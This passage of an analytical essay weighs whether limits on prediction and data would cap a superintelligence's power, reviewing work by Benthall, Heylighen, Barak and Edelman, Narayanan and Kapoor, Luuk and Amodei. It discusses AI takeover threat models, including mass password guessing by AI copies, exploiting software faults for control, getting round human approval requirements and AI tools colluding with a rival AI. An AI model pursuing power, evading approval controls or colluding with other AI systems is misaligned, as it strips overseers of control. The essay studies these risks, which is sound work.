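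Such an estimate needs the three parts of a decision problem, which Dominitz and Manski use to analyse intelligence. These are a set of possible actions C, a set of possible states of the world S, and a function *w*(*c*, *s*) that gives the value of action *c* in state *s*. Suppose one action is worth 10 if a security team is distracted and 0 if it isn't, while another is worth 4 in both cases. The first action is better only if the probability that the team is distracted is above 40%. If the agent can't learn that probability, further thought won't settle the choice. Dominitz and Manski stress that there is rarely an action that is best in every state, so the ceiling on the agent's power also depends on how it handles uncertainty. And if a superintelligence could think of an action missing from C, our estimate would be too low.

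### The sceptical argument

The argument that limited signal means limited power has four premises:

1. An agent needs to predict the effects of its actions to gain power.
2. The world contains a limited amount of predictable structure.
3. People with ordinary tools already use most of it.
4. The rest would not give a superintelligence a decisive advantage.

Few authors defend all four premises, but each has supporters. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, treats prediction as central to the skills an AI would need to take over. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that reliable information about societies, markets and other complex systems soon runs out. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, think that human leaders already plan about as far ahead as the world allows. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal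 Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that a superintelligence would act like a separate species. They also argue that people with good tools can keep up with AI and that its abilities won't easily turn into power.

### Power without better prediction

Benthall starts with prediction because it helps with many other tasks. Hacking, for example, partly involves predicting how a computer network will respond. He lists four ways for an AI to improve its predictions: calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with a better prior (its beliefs before it sees any data) and getting better data. Accuracy can't improve once the calculations are perfect, and hardware limits speed. The AI also can't choose a better prior intelligently, since any good reason to change its beliefs would have to come from data. Data is the only factor with no known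 limit, and to get more of it the AI has to interact with the world. Benthall concludes that an AI can't keep improving its predictions just by rewriting itself.

Limits on prediction matter less if present performance is far below them. AlphaFold more than doubled the best scores for hard proteins, mainly by making better use of data that other teams also had. An AI connected to the internet can also collect new data continuously. Benthall calls his own argument less than decisive.

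An agent can also become more powerful without predicting anything better than people do. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, divides an agent's impact into what it achieves through its own discoveries, by following known procedures, and simply by having control. For example, someone with the authority to switch off a city's electricity can do enormous harm without any special insight.

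Speed and numbers have a similar effect. Suppose one online account in 1,000 has an obvious password, and a hacker can try 100 accounts a day. She breaks into one account every ten days on average. Ten thousand copies of an AI that works at the same speed would break into about 1,000 accounts a day, although each copy has the same chance of success as she does.

Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can copy an AI together with everything it has learned, and that the copies can share new experience. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. If that continued for eight years, a job that now costs $1 billion would cost about $15,000.

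Software already provides an example of what speed can do. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI translated the roughly 500,000 lines of code in Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The job didn't require discovering any new regularity, because the rules of both languages were public and programmers could test whether the translated code worked. A human team could have done it, but probably much more slowly.

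So power does require some prediction. The hacker has to know that the right password will open an account. But the sceptical argument depends on the stronger claim that an agent can't gain much power unless it predicts better than its rivals, and that claim is false.

### Where structure runs out

The premise that predictable structure is limited is easier to defend. Heylighen accepts that more computation greatly improves performance at chess, coding and proving theorems, but he expects diminishing returns for the complex systems that most decisions concern. For instance, crime statistics may show where crime is most likely, but no system could predict who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has data on everyone's feelings and circumstances.

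Dominitz and Manski describe a gap in the data that more data of the same kind can't fill. Recent US election polls often get answers from fewer than 2% of the people they contact. Suppose 2% answer and 55% of them support a candidate. Without assumptions about the people who didn't answer, her support among everyone contacted could be from about 1% to 99%. Calling ten times as many people wouldn't narrow that range if the response rate stayed the same. If we assume that the people who didn't answer differ from those who did by at most five points, the range shrinks to 50–60%, but the poll contains no evidence for this assumption. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine-learning systems will outperform people at this kind of problem. A superintelligence might do better if it could get other data, such as records of past voting by district.

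These limits apply to particular targets. Heylighen argues that no computer could plan how to remove every obstacle to an AI's goal, because the obstacles are endless and include hurricanes, termites, software bugs and every living person. He compares the problem to chess, where about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns allow some 4 × 10⁸⁸ games, more than the number of particles in the universe.

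Chess is a poor example for Heylighen's argument. The best programs can't examine every possible game either, yet they beat every human player because they only have to find better moves than their opponents. An AI that wanted power would likewise need a plan that worked against its rivals, not a perfect one. Heylighen himself explains that people and language models avoid endless searches by considering only plausible next steps. He adds that language models wouldn't propose a monstrous plan, because they learn human values along with their sense of what is plausible. But that is a claim about what AI will want to do, so it doesn't establish a limit on AI's power.

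An agent can also choose where to compete. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs only one strategy that gives it a large advantage over people, so a sceptic has to rule out all of them. Having many strategies to try helps an AI in the same way as having many people to persuade, but it helps less if the strategies tend to fail for the same reason, such as an alert security team. The successful strategy also has to bring power, and predicting the tides perfectly, for example, would bring hardly any.

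Mathematics and software are favourable domains because an agent can make a lot of progress in them by thinking. The 2026 results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. The proof uses Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A politician who wonders whether a tax cut will win her the next election has no such check and must wait for the vote, which happens only once and depends on events that no available data reveal.

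Research may also be harder for AI when the question is less well defined. Heylighen cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues in which AI agents still did much worse than people on open-ended research questions, though the study covered only two cases.

A superintelligence that excelled only at pure mathematics would gain little power from it directly. Software is more worrying, because banks, power stations and armies depend on it. An agent that could find and exploit software faults much faster than people could repair them might gain a great deal of control, even if it predicted elections no better than a good journalist does.

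### Do people already use most of the structure?

Barak and Edelman argue that extra information processing helps less as plans reach further into the future. They expect business and politics to resemble the weather in this respect, so an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

They support this with data that Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues collected on the cognitive tests that Swedish men took for the army.

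| Occupation | Average test score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
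| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of the largest companies earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean.

The test could not have shown this even if it were true. Its scores run from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2, so even a group of only geniuses would average just about two standard deviations above the mean. Chief executives' scores also rise with the size of the company, as we would expect if ability helped people run large companies. Companies choose their leaders for many other qualities too, including stamina, connections and a desire for the job. Few people have all of these, so those chosen will rarely have the highest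 test scores, even if intelligence greatly affects how well they do the job.

The table also covers only humans. The gap between an average Swede and a Swedish doctor may be tiny compared with the gap between the doctor and a superintelligence, and we can't extrapolate that far from these scores.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more directly testable prediction. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform people who use AI themselves in areas such as forecasting and persuasion. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, counts this among the predictions that have already proved false or soon will. That seems premature. The best forecasting bots have so far only matched professionals. AI has beaten expert debaters at persuasion, but the debaters had to write their own messages, so the experiments didn't test people using AI. The persuasion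 results do show that unaided people were further from the limit of how persuasive one can be than many would have guessed.

The premises about limited structure may also prove too much, because they could have supported the same conclusion about our ancestors, and it would have been wrong. A few million years ago, apes already knew where to find fruit, which animals to avoid and how their rivals were likely to behave. An observer might have concluded that a somewhat more intelligent ape would gain little, since the weather, diseases and other apes would remain largely unpredictable. Those things are still hard to predict, but the descendants of one group of apes now decide whether the others survive.

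Barak and Edelman reply that human success comes mainly from our ability to pass on knowledge, not from the intelligence of individuals. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more work to build on. They estimate that the scientific revolution increased economic output 10,000-fold, although human brains stayed the same. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that accumulated tools and knowledge already make modern people superintelligent compared with their distant ancestors.

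This reply weakens the comparison between intelligent apes and superintelligent machines, but it also points to one of AI's advantages. A person needs about twenty years of education before doing research, and then has to teach each student separately, whereas a company can copy a trained AI in minutes. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of superintelligent systems would eventually evolve much faster than ours. If shared knowledge made people powerful, machines that share it faster could become even more powerful.

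The history of apes and people shows that someone could have made the sceptical argument before and been wrong, but it doesn't prove that another leap of this size is possible. It also doesn't support the idea that a leap would be quick, since people with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for most of their history.

### When a remaining advantage is decisive

Barak and Edelman compare an AI that pursues long-term goals with people who have AI tools for short tasks, such as writing software or designing bridges. They imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. If AI engineers do most of the useful work in both, the fully automated company's only advantage is better strategy, which they expect to add little.

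But a small advantage can decide a contest with many rounds, as it can in repeated betting, although it hardly matters in a single round. Running a company is like the long contest, because managers make thousands of decisions and most mistakes do limited damage. An attempt to seize power may be more like a single round, because people could shut the AI down if it failed.

The comparison between the companies also assumes that people can rely on their AI tools. If the AI engineers in the human-led company are copies of the AI that runs its rival, they might not work equally hard for both companies. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI that has only short-term goals, which would have no reason to help a rival take over. That would reduce the danger if such systems remain competitive. But a developer can build an agent with long-term goals by letting it plan a short task, check the result and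 plan the next one. As with the twenty-step plan in an earlier example, the agent doesn't have to foresee how all the steps will turn out.

A requirement for human approval can reduce an AI's advantage in speed. Luuk tested this in a simulation in which agents search for useful discoveries. In the digital version of the task, a highly intelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten of the steps required slow authorisation, because both agents had to wait equally long for permission. If the AI could get round the controls while people continued to follow them, the delays would slow down only the people.

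Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and institutions to keep much of this control. In a podcast episode described by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor argues that even a capable system can't gain real power unless people and institutions make choices that allow it. He and Narayanan also note that electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Such delays are likely in many industries. But companies may still make the dangerous choice to give their AI more freedom, because it could save them money or help them overtake competitors. An AI that people trust with their computers, money and laboratories would need much less superhuman skill to become powerful.

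### The opposite argument

Inferring unlimited power from large headroom is just as hard to justify. A superintelligence might be far better than people at designing drugs, chips or weapons and still lack the materials, test results or time to make them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) criticises the unstated assumption that self-improving AI systems would stop improving only when they reached the limits of intelligence. They could stop much earlier because of limits on silicon chips, neural networks or training data.

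How far self-improvement goes also depends on how quickly it gets harder. Benthall analyses this with an equation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014):

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is an AI's intelligence, *O* is the effort that goes into improving it, and *R* is its resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. An AI that doubled its intelligence every year would be 1,024 times as intelligent after ten years. If resistance also grows in proportion to intelligence, intelligence increases by the same amount each year. An AI that added its starting level every year would be only 11 times as intelligent by then. Benthall considers the second case much less dangerous. But we don't know how much power a given increase in intelligence would bring, and an 11-fold increase might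 be enough to make an AI dangerous.

The time experiments take can limit progress no matter how intelligent an AI becomes. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with three years of thinking and seven of laboratory work and trials. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need seven years. If it also chose its experiments well enough to need only half as many, the total could fall to three and a half years.

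Luuk calculates how much better choices could speed up discovery. In his model an agent faces many ideas, of which a fraction *r* are productive. With probability β it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking a productive idea is therefore

β + (1 − β)*r*

If only 1% of ideas are productive, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 90.1% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 10.9% of the time, so the first is about 8 times as fast. As productive ideas become rarer, this advantage approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9 but never exceeds it.

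In Luuk's simulations of these two agents, the more intelligent one was between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast. The 1.8 comes from a case with no worthless ideas. Even an agent that always picked the best idea took 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one. Luuk concludes that controlling what AI can do and know matters more than limiting its intelligence, and that the protection is weakest for purely digital tasks.

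The ceiling of 9 depends on the numbers Luuk chose. Nobody has measured β for human scientists, and if it were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the ceiling would be 900. His model also assumes that every test takes the same time for every agent, but a real superintelligence could look for quicker tests, use simulations for some of them or run many at once. His result shows that slow experiments can limit progress, but not how much they will limit it in biology or engineering.

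Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are of little use without planes. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive explainer of his argument, lists five things that can hold progress back: experiments that take time, missing data, intrinsically complex systems, human resistance and the laws of physics. His examples of complexity include the chaotic motion of three bodies orbiting each other.

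Amodei still expected AI to make biology progress about ten times as fast, so discoveries that would have taken 50 to 100 years might take 5 to 10. He thought AI would gradually find ways around many of the obstacles, for example by designing better experiments. It is therefore possible to accept most of the limits that sceptics emphasise and still expect enormous changes. His estimate is a judgement, though, and he has a commercial interest in high expectations for AI.

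Amodei's view of the risks does not depend on unlimited intelligence either. In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats his earlier definition of powerful AI, which includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and writes that this is the level that raises concerns for civilisation. He compares a large number of such systems to a country of geniuses in a data centre, and thinks this country would have a good chance of taking over the world if it tried. Limits on experiments, data and prediction would apply to it, but also to its opponents, who might need years to build a defence against a weapon it had already finished.
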